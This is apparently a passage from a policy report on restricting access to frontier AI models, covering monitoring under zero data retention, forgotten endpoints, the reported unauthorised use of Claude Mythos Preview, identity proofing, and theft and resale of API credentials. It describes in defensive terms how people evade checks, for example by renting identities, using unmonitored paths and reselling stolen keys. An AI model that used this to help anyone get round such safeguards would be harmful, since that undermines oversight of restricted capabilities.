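Agreements not to retain data can have a similar effect. Many business customers want zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no copy of their requests or the model's answers. This protects trade secrets, but it also prevents staff from reviewing a customer's earlier requests when a later one looks suspicious. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic acknowledged that requiring 30-day retention for Fable 5 "carries real costs for us with customers", but defended the requirement as a way to study and counter jailbreaks. By September 2026 it also had a product called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs 2026: *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). So a path without retention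 can still be monitored, but how well depends on what the software can recognise before the text is gone, and on whether its alerts reach someone who can close the account.

Test systems are usually forgotten in more ordinary ways. An engineer opens an endpoint for a week's trial, leaves logging off because no customer will use it, and then moves to another team while the endpoint keeps running. Months later, a colleague loads a newer model onto the same server, and the previously harmless endpoint becomes a path to a restricted capability. An automatic expiry date deals with most such cases, because a forgotten endpoint will close by itself and anyone who still needs it will say so.

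Exemptions are harder to remove because they exist for a good reason. Researchers who study misuse have to send requests that the filters would block, and evaluators have to turn off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. But if the same classifier both blocks requests and alerts the safety team, switching it off for an evaluator also stops the alerts. The provider should separate the two functions, so that an exempt user's requests go through but still leave a record that somebody reads. An exempt path arguably needs closer monitoring than an ordinary one, because monitoring is the main safeguard left on it.

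### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a small group was using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. The report relied on an anonymous source and on documentation that Bloomberg had viewed.

Anthropic confirmed much less. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its third-party vendor environments, but it did not confirm that anyone had gained access. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company works with a small number of outside vendors to develop its models, and it had so far detected no breach outside the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems.

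The rest comes from Bloomberg and its source. The source said that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, and had used it regularly since. One person involved had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for an outside company, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group reportedly used the model to build simple websites rather than to attack anyone, and that the source claimed the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. On 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited Bloomberg as saying that the group still had access.

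Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the source's account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model at that moment, but weaker evidence of when the access began. It can't show that every member's use was harmless.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. Jungco's early article, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, described the scope of the access as unclear and quoted another outlet as saying it was not clear which vendor was involved. An unsigned summary, Inblix's *White House Suspects China-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Powerful AI*, states that the group had access for two weeks before losing it, but Anthropic does not seem to have confirmed this. The figure may only be the time between 7 April, the date on Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026)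 for Mythos Preview, and Bloomberg's article, which appeared exactly two weeks later.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg's report. Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), assumed that Anthropic was not detecting the access. He said that failing to have first-rate anomaly detection would be "wildly irresponsible" if the model were as dangerous as the company's marketing implied. Williams is an outsider, but good monitoring of the vendor's path would probably have caught two weeks of regular use. The monitoring may also have been designed to detect cyberattacks, in which case it would likely not have flagged a request for a simple website. To notice a prohibited party who makes harmless requests, someone has to compare the people using a path with the people authorized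 to use it.

A contractor who evaluates models needs access to them, but a provider can limit that access to what the job requires. The inventory entry for a contractor environment should name the individuals who may use it, the models they may reach and the date the work ends, and the provider should enforce these limits itself instead of leaving them to the vendor. If the source was right about the other unreleased models, access on this path extended well beyond the one model.

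The approved partners had the same weakness on a larger scale. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that although Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. As a hypothetical example, if 2,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. With only 200 people, it would be about 18%.

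Lindner also thought that if a random online forum could get in, China must already have done so, but his only evidence was the incident itself. In June, a separate report, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), said that the government imposed its export controls partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which organisation this was or how it gained access, and Anthropic said that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

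The suspicion may have concerned a customer that Anthropic had approved. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says that Anthropic had made Mythos available to an entity abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and a source close to Anthropic says the case involved a global telecom company. If both reports refer to the same case, the allegedly prohibited party used a path that Anthropic knew about and controlled. In that case, a better inventory wouldn't have helped, because the disagreement was about who should have access.

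### Uneven revocation in June 2026

WIRED identified the telecom company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom was among roughly 150 organisations that joined Project Glasswing in early June. Shortly afterwards, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the company's access, and Anthropic complied immediately. Administration officials told Axios that they had threatened export controls, but WIRED reported that no threat had been made at that point. SK Telecom has said it has no ties to China. It had seven employees there in 2024, and the security concern was mainly about its parent, SK Group, which has large interests in China.

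Removing one organisation from a list of approved customers is one of the simplest kinds of revocation, and it needn't affect anyone else. But the chip maker SK hynix, which belongs to the same group, had received Mythos access in the same expansion. A provider that removes a customer because of its parent company should be able to find the parent's other companies in its records and decide whether they keep access.

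The order of 12 June was much harder to carry out. On 30 June Anthropic said it had switched off both models because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, a reason its first statement had left out.

Even that shutdown left one version of Mythos running. A week after the order, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that some early testers could still use Mythos Preview. Cisco and Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, confirmed that they had kept access. Sources disagree on whether Enisa, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ever had it. Constantin and heise describe Enisa as having lost access, while Outlook Business lists it among invited organisations that were denied entry after the order. Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg.

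The public facts don't settle why Cisco and Dragos kept the model while Enisa went without. The most likely explanation for the two companies is that the order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and so didn't cover the older preview. This doesn't explain Enisa, unless Anthropic had offered it only the newer model or had separately decided to stop serving some foreign organisations. Constantin's article suggests that access followed the export rule, which fits because Cisco and Dragos are American and Enisa is European. But a large company like Cisco also employs foreign nationals, and a rule about nationality would have excluded them too if it had covered the preview.

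Revoking a model by name leaves other versions with similar abilities in use. The government suspended Mythos 5 but not Mythos Preview, which had already found thousands of software vulnerabilities, so it didn't fully withdraw the capability. But if its only concern was the jailbreak of Fable 5, it had no need to suspend the preview.

Contracts complicate revocation further. An early tester may have a separate agreement with its own notice period, or receive the model through an account missing from the main customer database. The inventory therefore needs an entry for each version on each path under each type of contract. Three versions on four paths under two types of contract produce up to 24 entries, and the provider may have to switch off each one separately. Before acting on an instruction, staff can use this list to check which entries it covers and ask the government or their own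 managers about the rest.

### An invented provider with four paths

Suppose a provider called Tarn has a restricted model that is good at finding flaws in software. Sixty approved organisations use it through Tarn's public API or a cloud platform. Many more customers use the same services but can access only Tarn's ordinary models. A contractor with 40 testers evaluates the restricted model with its filters off. Tarn's engineers once opened an internal test endpoint for it, again without filters.

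| Path | Who authenticates the user | Who can read the traffic | Who can revoke access | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Tarn, through each customer's key | Tarn's safety team, for 30 days | Tarn | 5 minutes |
| Cloud platform | The cloud company | The cloud company stores it; Tarn's software scans it and alerts Tarn's safety team | The cloud company, at Tarn's request | 1 day |
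| Contractor environment | The contractor, whose 40 testers share one key to Tarn's model | The contractor, which stores it but doesn't review it | Tarn, for the whole firm; the contractor, for one tester | 1 hour for the firm, up to 1 week for one tester |
| Internal test endpoint | Nobody; any computer on the office network can connect | Nobody; it keeps no records | Nobody in particular, since the engineer who built it has left | Unknown |

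Tarn left the test endpoint out of its first draft of this table and found it by comparing usage figures. In one day, its own servers processed 8,050 million tokens. The public API's records accounted for 8,000 million and the contractor's for 40 million, which left 10 million unexplained. The cloud platform, which runs a separate copy of the model, processed another 1,950 million tokens that day.

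Tarn monitors two of the four paths to the model, the public API and the cloud platform. Together they carry 9,950 million of the 10,000 million tokens, so Tarn could truthfully announce that it monitors 99.5% of its traffic. That figure would be misleading, because both unmonitored paths lead to the restricted model without its filters, and a prohibited party needs only one path and has no reason to choose the busiest.

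Suppose a government orders Tarn to withdraw the restricted model from everyone at once. The public API stops serving it within five minutes, but Tarn would be wrong to announce then that it had complied. The contractor keeps access for up to an hour, the cloud platform serves the model until the next day, and the test endpoint keeps running until someone works out how to switch it off.

Some of the repairs are easy. Tarn can close the test endpoint as soon as it finds the server. It can give each of the contractor's testers a separate credential, so that it can remove one person without stopping the other 39, and it can send the contractor's traffic to its own safety team. The cloud platform repair will take longer because Tarn has to negotiate. If the cloud company agrees to act within an hour, Tarn will have three paths, all monitored, and a full withdrawal will take at most an hour.

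The table will go out of date as soon as a team signs a new reseller or opens another endpoint. Tarn can slow this by configuring its network to block each endpoint on its own servers from reaching the weights until the endpoint has an inventory entry with a named owner and an expiry date. It can also repeat the token comparison every day. But if the two counts normally differ by 0.05% because of rounding and failed requests, a hidden path that carries fewer than about 4 million tokens a day will look like an ordinary discrepancy.

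## Checking who the customer is

However a customer reaches a model, somebody has to open an account first, and that is usually the best chance to find out who the customer is. Identity proofing establishes this "to some degree of assurance", according to *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025). NIST, the American standards agency, published the guidelines for federal agencies, and private companies may follow them voluntarily.

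The guidelines don't cover whether a person is entitled to the service. Identity proofing may establish that an applicant is Maria Silva of Porto, born in 1988, but the provider still has to apply its access conditions to decide whether she may use the model.

### Checking a person

Identity proofing has three steps. In the first, resolution, the provider collects enough information to single out one individual, typically a name, a date of birth, an address and an official number such as a passport number. In the second, validation, it checks that the applicant's identity document is genuine and the details are correct. In the third, verification, it checks that the applicant is the person the government issued the document to.

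In an online check, the applicant photographs the document with a phone. Software checks for security features and signs of tampering, and compares the printed details with those in the machine-readable strip. Temoshok and colleagues allow this software to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones.

The provider then compares the details with a database, either the issuing authority's own records or a source that draws on them. This can expose a convincing document for a person who doesn't exist. The guidelines also require a search of death records, which helps to catch people who use a dead relative's identity. A provider with customers in a hundred countries will find database matching difficult, because many governments don't open their records to foreign companies.

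The customer then takes a selfie, which software compares with the portrait on the document. Under the guidelines, the software may match the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons and reject the right person at most once in 100. A liveness test checks that the camera is filming a living person and not a photograph or a mask, and it must let through fewer than 7% of attempts to fool it. The guidelines acknowledge that the available defences against forged images and video don't stop every forgery.

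These figures are limits, and a good system should do better. But at a provider that only just met them, an honest applicant would pass the document check 90% of the time and the face match 99% of the time, so about 11% would fail on the first attempt. If the errors were independent, as they might be when the cause is bad lighting, a second attempt would cut that to about 1%. It would also raise a forger's chance of getting a false document accepted from 10% to 19%, so the number of retries affects security as well as customer service.

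### Assurance levels

Temoshok and colleagues define three identity assurance levels (IALs), and below them a category with no proofing. The levels depend partly on the strength of the evidence, which they grade as fair, strong or superior. A mobile phone account can be fair evidence. Strong evidence must include a portrait or another biometric characteristic and come from an issuer under public oversight. Superior evidence also carries the issuer's digital signature, as the chip in a modern passport does.

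| Level | Evidence | How the check takes place | What it is designed to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proofing | None | No check | Nothing |
| IAL1 | One piece, of any grade | Online or on site, with or without staff | Automated sign-ups, invented identities, use of compromised personal data |
| IAL2 | One superior piece, two strong ones, or one strong and one fair | As for IAL1, with stricter checks of ownership | Also targeted attacks, simple forgeries, stolen documents |
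| IAL3 | As for IAL2, plus a biometric sample that the provider keeps | On site, with a trained member of staff present or on a video link | Also advanced forgeries, and customers who later deny having enrolled |

In the 2017 edition, IAL1 meant that nobody had checked the applicant's identity, so a service claiming IAL1 under those rules offered much less assurance than one claiming it now.

A document's grade also depends on how the provider reads it. A passport counts as superior only if the provider verifies the digital signature on its chip. If the provider only photographs the page, the passport counts as strong, and one strong document is enough for IAL1 but not for IAL2.

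### Checking a company

The NIST guidelines cover only natural persons, so they set no assurance levels for companies. To check a company, a provider usually starts by looking up its legal name, address and registration number in an official register. A match shows that the company exists, but anyone can copy an entry from a public register. The provider therefore also needs evidence that the applicant is authorized to act for the company, such as a letter from a director named in the register, and must verify the applicant's own identity.

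After checking a company's registration, staff or software trace its shareholders up to the people at the top of the chain and apply the provider's regional and ownership rules to them.

The provider also compares the names of the company, its directors and its owners with sanctions lists. Searching for exact matches can miss people whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, as many Arabic, Russian and Chinese names do. Searching for near matches catches more of these spellings but also returns people with similar names who aren't on the lists, so somebody has to tell them apart by date of birth or address. The provider should repeat the search whenever a list changes, because a government may sanction a company years after the company signed up.

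Finally, the provider asks what the company wants the model for. It can at least check whether the answer is plausible. If a bakery says it wants to analyse malware, for example, the provider should ask further questions. The provider can also compare the answer with the company's later requests.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves before using its advanced models through the API, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). By October 2026, the requirement also applied to other parts of its business. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says the company may ask for a business check, an identity check or both before giving customers access to certain products, features, models or programmes. Advertisers need only the business check.

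For the business check, OpenAI asks for the organisation's legal name, address, and activities or intended use. It may also ask for a tax or registration number, official documents and proof that the applicant has authority to act. It may check these details against registration or tax records and run "compliance or risk screening", which presumably includes sanctions lists. For the identity check, the applicant needs an original photo ID from a supported country and, if OpenAI requests it, a selfie. One person can verify only one account or organisation. Separately, OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks users for a government document to confirm that they are eligible, and makes no exceptions.

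Anthropic began checking identities later, and started with consumers. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026) reports that a privacy policy in force since 8 July covers the checks for Free, Pro and Max accounts. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, as it stood at the end of August 2026, the company was introducing checks for "a few use cases". It might ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Individuals need a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also supply their legal name, address and registration number, a requirement that Anthropic seems to have added after June.

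Neither company claims a NIST level for its checks. Both ask an individual for a photograph of one document. Under NIST's evidence rules, that would reach IAL1 at most, unless the check also includes a step that neither help page mentions, such as reading a passport's chip.

An applicant who fails OpenAI's verification keeps whatever access they already had, but nobody can override the result manually or explain it in detail. Anthropic allows several attempts and provides a form for contacting its staff. However, it may also ban an account after verification, and the customer can then lose access they had already paid for.

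### A million applicants

Even a fairly accurate check makes many errors when it is applied to a large population. Suppose that 1,000,000 people apply to a service and that 1% of them, or 10,000, are prohibited. If the check stops 90% of the prohibited applicants and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest, it stops 9,000 prohibited applicants, misses 1,000, and refuses 9,900 legitimate applicants.

The check reduces the prohibited share of the people admitted from 1% to about 0.1%, but more than half of the 18,900 people it refuses are entitled to use the service. The share of refusals that are mistaken grows as prohibited applicants become rarer. If only 0.1% of the million applicants were prohibited, the same check would stop 900 of them and refuse 9,990 legitimate users, so eleven out of every twelve refusals would be mistakes.

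Appeals can restore access for many of the legitimate users who were refused, but they also let in more prohibited users and take staff time. Suppose everyone who was refused in the first case appeals, and staff reinstate 90% of the legitimate users and, by mistake, 5% of the prohibited ones. The number of legitimate users shut out falls from 9,900 to 990, while the number of prohibited users inside rises from 1,000 to 1,450. If each appeal takes 15 minutes, staff will spend 4,725 hours on appeals, nearly a year's work for three people.

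### Who uses the account afterwards

All these figures apply only if the person checked is also the person who will use the model. Identity proofing shows who opened an account but can't show who uses it later. They may be different people even when nobody is dishonest, since colleagues often share a company's API key.

It also allows a prohibited party to rent another person's identity. In an investigation for the newsletter ChinaTalk in December 2026, Cheng found that brokers were paying people a few dollars or less to open or verify Claude accounts for strangers.

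A more accurate check does little to stop people who knowingly take it for someone else for money, because its results are already correct. The document is genuine, the database confirms it, and the face belongs to a living person who matches the portrait. Temoshok and colleagues require providers to send a notice after each successful check so that victims of identity theft can object, but these applicants have no wish to object. Their table of threats includes applicants whom an attacker has tricked into taking the check, but not those who take it knowingly for money.

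Suppose that half of the 10,000 prohibited applicants in the example rent an identity and that this always works. The check now stops 4,500 of the 10,000 and misses 5,500. It still refuses 9,900 legitimate users, so it burdens the provider and its honest customers as much as before while stopping half as many prohibited applicants.

### Privacy and missing documents

A customer who takes the check hands over a passport image and often a scan of their face. If the scan is stolen, they can't change their face as they could a password. Anthropic leaves the images with its contractor, Persona Identities, and views them there when needed, for example to review an appeal. It says it does not copy the images or train models on them. This keeps the images off Anthropic's systems, but Persona still holds a collection that would be valuable to a thief.

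A provider could reduce the risk by having the images deleted as soon as the check is over and keeping only the result, but it could then no longer notice that the same face had been used to open fifty accounts. The guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues permit searches for such duplicates after an assessment of the privacy risks, and allow one false alarm per 1,000 searches. With a million applicants, the software could wrongly match 1,000 people to somebody else, so the guidelines forbid refusing anyone until a member of staff has looked at the case.

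Some people can't take the check because they lack an accepted document. OpenAI and Anthropic both reject expired documents, temporary paper ones and digital driving licences. OpenAI accepts residence permits, which should help people who live outside their own country, but Anthropic's examples of accepted documents don't include them. Other people have a valid document but fail the check and can't try again. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes how the name on a Taiwanese identity card, written in Chinese, didn't match the English name on the account. The developer changed the account name to match a passport, but the system didn't allow a second attempt. Another forum user, ryanlldridge, submitted a screen capture instead of a photograph of the document and couldn't try again either. Two posts can't show how common such cases are, but a member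 of staff could have corrected either mistake in minutes.

Temoshok and colleagues recommend several remedies. A provider can accept different combinations of evidence, or post a code to an address that it has confirmed. It can also have trained staff, called "trusted referees", decide cases that don't fit the standard procedure, and let someone vouch for an applicant who is homeless, for instance. Face-matching software may perform at most 25% worse for any demographic group than for the population as a whole, so if it wrongly rejects 1% of people overall, it may wrongly reject no more than 1.25% of women or of people with dark skin. Each remedy also gives dishonest applicants another way to try to pass the check, so the guidelines require all the options to provide comparable assurance.

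### The suspensions of autumn 2026

In October 2026, holders of Russian passports began to report that Anthropic had suspended their accounts immediately after they verified their identity. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from Reddit, X and Telegram, including one from a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes similar complaints from users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia. In November, EconoTimes reported account closures after checks of Chinese passports, although other users kept their access.

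Anthropic's published rules don't exclude people by nationality, but the complaints raised the suspicion that it was doing so. When Tech Times UK reported them on 30 October, Anthropic had not addressed them publicly, and there was no verified evidence that nationality alone was the cause. Reports of people passing the check also count against a simple ban on Russian citizens. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* mentions people who passed with Russian driving licences, and Kommersant's *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль* (2026) mentions others who passed and kept their accounts.

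Kommersant also reports that Anthropic asked for documents only when activity looked suspicious, possibly including signs that a user was hiding their location. If so, many of the people who took the check were already close to suspension, and the passport may have led to the suspension or made no difference. It isn't possible to tell which from the users' stories. Anthropic could find out by comparing suspension rates for Russian and other passport holders whose accounts had shown the same warning signs, but it has published no such figures.

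At the end of November, Ivan Kopylov of the Russian company MWS AI estimated that nine in ten active Russian accounts had met some restriction, from a request for documents to a complete block. Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026) reports his estimate that fewer than 5% of the users asked for documents had passed. The evidence is thin, consisting of information from market participants, social media posts and a survey of subscribers, according to UA.News' *Nearly 90% of Russian users have lost access to Claude*, and Anthropic had not confirmed the result. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, so it was entitled to refuse anyone who was there, and the 5% figure, even if right, doesn't measure wrongful refusals. People like the subscriber in New Zealand do have a grievance, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of them there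 are.

Appeals don't settle who the customer is either. Mosregtoday's *Забанили после загранпаспорта* retells a man's story that Anthropic blocked his account after he showed a Russian passport, gave him no specific reason, and restored the account about three hours after he appealed. By his own account he was using Claude from Russia, so if the story is true, the appeal restored access to someone the regional policy excludes.

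The lack of explanation made all this worse. The NIST guidelines require a notice of suspension to include the reason and any means of redress. One user in Georgia reportedly received a message that referred only to "a large number of signals" of policy violations. Providers have a reason to be discreet, since a detailed explanation would show prohibited parties what to change. The guidelines also require that failed applicants can't work out which of their details were correct. But Anthropic could still name the category of problem, such as location, employer or an unreadable document. Honest customers would then know what to appeal against, and Anthropic wouldn't have to reveal how it detected the problem.

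### When a check is worth its cost

One argument for identity checks is that they deter misuse. Without a check, one person can open a hundred accounts with a hundred email addresses. If each identity document can verify only one account, a hundred accounts require a hundred willing people. At three dollars a person, that would cost only $300, which won't stop a well-funded laboratory, but finding and managing the people takes time. Checks also deter people who don't want to attach their real name to what they plan to do. How many they deter is hard to measure, because people who never apply leave no record.

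The stronger argument for identity proofing is that it makes misuse traceable. When a provider finds misuse on a proofed account, it has a name and a document to investigate, and can look for the same person elsewhere on its service. Without proofing, a ban applies only to the account. A company founder told Kommersant that an employee who lost access to Claude had registered again. Even a rented identity gives investigators a lead, since a person who verified an account for a stranger may be able to tell them who paid. Checks on companies give better leads, because directors have a business and a reputation to lose.

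Checks also cost the provider revenue, which gives it a reason to make them lenient. Vedomosti estimated from Anthropic's share prospectus that customers whom the company later judged to have broken its rules may have paid it between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 5–7% of its revenue. Those customers came from all over the world, but the estimate suggests why the sales department shouldn't decide how strict the check is.

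Much of the balance depends on whom the provider checks. For a restricted model with a few hundred approved organisations, thorough checks are affordable, and staff can deal with each mistake individually. For a public service, checking only suspicious accounts avoids most of the wrongful refusals. Suppose the provider in the example asks for documents only from the 50,000 of its million applicants who show warning signs, and that this group includes 6,000 of the 10,000 prohibited applicants. With the same error rates and no rented identities, it stops 5,400 prohibited applicants and wrongly refuses only 440 legitimate users. The other 4,000 prohibited applicants never face a check, so the provider will have to find them by what they do with the model.

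## Tying each request to the customer

Providers usually identify a customer's requests by the API key sent with them, but the key proves only that the sender has a copy of it. If a thief copies the key, the customer still has the original and may not notice the theft.

Keys also get copied during ordinary work. A programmer puts a key in a script, a colleague borrows the script, and someone later publishes it with the key still inside. A stranger who finds the key can then use the model through the account of a customer who passed every identity check.

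### Credentials that are harder to steal

A provider can make a stolen credential less useful by limiting how long it works, which machine can use it, or where requests may come from.

A short-lived token limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. The customer's software proves its identity to an identity service, often the company's own sign-in system, and receives a token that expires after a short period, such as one hour. If a thief steals a credential at a random point in its life, then on average a key that the customer replaces every 90 days will work for another 45 days, and a one-hour token for another 30 minutes. Many keys have no expiry date and work until somebody disables them.

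A credential can also be bound to a machine. In mutual TLS, the customer's computer presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key by signing data from the connection. The key never crosses the network, so nobody can copy it from the traffic or from a log of requests. Storing the key in a security chip makes it hard to copy even for someone who breaks into the computer.

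A network allowlist is a list of addresses from which the provider accepts a customer's credential. It prevents a stranger who finds a key in published code from using it at an unlisted address, but it doesn't stop someone who sends requests from inside the customer's network.

| Credential or limit | What it stops | What it costs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | People without a copy | Almost nothing to set up | Anyone with a copy can use it until somebody disables it |
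| Short-lived token | Use of old copies from code, logs and backups | An identity service that has to stay online | An intruder on the customer's machine can obtain new tokens |
| Credential bound to a machine or certificate | Use from any other machine | Issuing, renewing and replacing certificates | Anyone who controls the machine can send requests through it |
| Network allowlist | Use from other networks | Updates whenever addresses change, and trouble for staff who travel | Insiders, and intruders already on the network |

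According to Ansari, OpenAI offers its business customers allowlists, mutual TLS and sign-in through OpenID Connect, a standard that lets a service rely on another organisation to verify users' identities. A provider could reasonably require these measures for a restricted model with a few hundred approved organisations. For a student trying out the API on a laptop in a café, an allowlist would fail when the student moved to another network, and a short-lived token is probably the most a provider can ask for.

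None of these measures identifies the person making a request. A certificate shows which machine sent the request, and an allowlist shows which network it came from. Linking the request to a person requires that person to sign in and a record of what they do afterwards.

### What a credential permits

Authorisation limits what a credential can do, and so what a thief can do with it. Ansari describes how the large platforms handled authorisation in May 2026. Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI use the permission systems of their parent clouds. On Bedrock, an administrator grants permissions to accounts and roles, so a company can let its "support chatbot" role call one model and nothing else. Google's permissions apply to projects and individual resources. OpenAI has roles for both organisations and projects, so someone can manage one project without controlling the others.

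Google adds a separate consent step for certain advanced models, including Claude Mythos and recent versions of Claude Opus, so general permission to use the platform isn't enough to use them.

Roles are most useful when they separate using a model from administering it. In 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig saw intruders use stolen cloud credentials to enable models that the account owner had never enabled and to turn off logging of their prompts. A role that could only send requests to one model would have allowed neither. In *LLMjacking*, a report for Sysdig, Brucato (2024) called the form that customers had to fill in before using some models a "speed bump" for attackers and warned against treating it as a security measure.

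Spending tiers limit how much a customer can use. OpenAI has a free tier and five paid ones, which customers reach after paying a total of $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000. Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its highest allowed up to 10 million. Amazon and Google set quotas that customers can ask to change. Amazon sets its quotas for each region and model.

Usage tiers restrict new accounts to low usage until they have a payment record, which limits unpaid bills and sudden abuse. But a prohibited party with $1,000 can still reach OpenAI's highest tier, and a thief who steals an established customer's key immediately gets that customer's tier. Customers can reduce the risk from stolen keys by setting a spending limit close to what each project needs, instead of relying on the provider's maximum.

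Ansari rates access control and rate limits as ready for use at all the platforms. But of the twenty governance mechanisms in the taxonomy, thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources, and only three against one with the resources of a state.

### How thieves steal and resell access

In May 2024, Brucato introduced the term "LLMjacking" for using someone else's paid access to a language model. Intruders had stolen cloud credentials from a system running an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and tried to reach Claude through the victim's account. Their software could test credentials for ten AI services. Brucato also found signs of a relay, which suggested that the intruders meant to sell access while the victim paid.

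The report's best-known figure, a cost of $46,080 a day, is a worst-case estimate. At the time, a customer could process 500,000 tokens a minute with Claude 2 in each cloud region, at an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens. That comes to $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day, per region, and Brucato assumed that a thief used the full quota in four regions around the clock. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), published in September, raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for the more expensive Claude 3 Opus. In October, Sysdig (2024) reported that one victim's actual bill was $30,000 after three hours.

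According to the September report, attackers' requests to Bedrock had numbered in the hundreds per day, but on 11 July 2024 Sysdig counted 61,000 in three hours. Even a crude alarm on request volume would have detected the increase. About 95% of the requests involved role-play, much of it sexual, so most of these users seem to have wanted free entertainment.

Some of the demand for stolen access came from people whom access conditions exclude. Sysdig found that sellers offered it to users whom AI services had banned and to entities in sanctioned countries. One user was running Claude on Bedrock with stolen credentials, and Sysdig traced him to a university in Russia because his request contained details of a student project. Anthropic's regional rule and the sign-up identity checks did not stop him because the account belonged to somebody else.

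In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over the resale of access to its Azure OpenAI Service. Two months later it named four of them, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources, broke into the customers' accounts and sold access with instructions for making harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on.

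Microsoft restricted the service to customers who met its eligibility criteria. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants used the service to make thousands of harmful images. But three of the alleged users, in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. If so, even a perfect content filter would not have stopped them, and only a better check on the credential could have kept them out. These are one side's allegations. Seizing the seller's website also had a limited effect, because each stolen key keeps working until its owner or the provider revokes it.

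People actively look for badly protected access to AI models. The security company GreyNoise runs honeypots, decoy servers that record whoever tries to use them. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 sessions on the company's AI decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 80,469 came in eleven days, from a campaign to find misconfigured servers that would pass requests on to commercial models. The requests named more than 73 models from all the major developers, and most were short, harmless messages such as "hi".

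GreyNoise judged that a professional group ran the larger campaign to compile a list of targets, and that security researchers were probably behind a smaller campaign in the same data. The figures count attempts against decoys, not thefts. They also don't show how many people were searching, since two network addresses produced 88% of the sessions.

In August 2026, Microsoft described what can happen when such a search succeeds. It had investigated break-ins involving three kinds of AI software: LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to model providers; RAGFlow, which lets models search documents; and Kestra, which runs automated workflows. In each case, Microsoft was fairly sure that the intruders had got in through software reachable from the internet. They wanted credentials and lasting access, and in two of the cases they also used the victims' computers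 to mine cryptocurrency.

The gateway was the most valuable target because it held the keys to several model providers and the keys it had issued to its users. Microsoft advises companies to protect gateways as carefully as their most sensitive stores of secrets. They should install updates promptly, keep administrative pages off the open internet, store provider keys in a dedicated secret store, and let the gateway connect only to the services it needs.

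Microsoft doesn't say how many victims there were, so the three cases don't show how common such break-ins are. Sysdig, GreyNoise and Microsoft all sell protection against these attacks, which is a reason to trust their counts and court filings more than their estimates of possible losses.

### When many people share one key

A gateway can also hide a customer's own users from the provider, even when nobody has broken into it. Suppose 300 researchers at a pharmaceutical company use a model through a gateway that holds one provider key, and one of them shares his access with an outsider. The provider notices 60 suspicious requests, but its records show only the company's key. The provider can cut off all 300 researchers or ask the company who sent the requests. The company won't be able to tell if its gateway recorded only a daily total.

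To restore the link, the company gives each researcher a separate credential for the gateway, ideally through the company's normal sign-in. For every request, the gateway records the user, the time, the model and an identifier that also appears in the provider's records. When the provider sends the company the identifiers of the 60 requests, an administrator can look up the sender and disable that person's credential while the other 299 researchers keep working.

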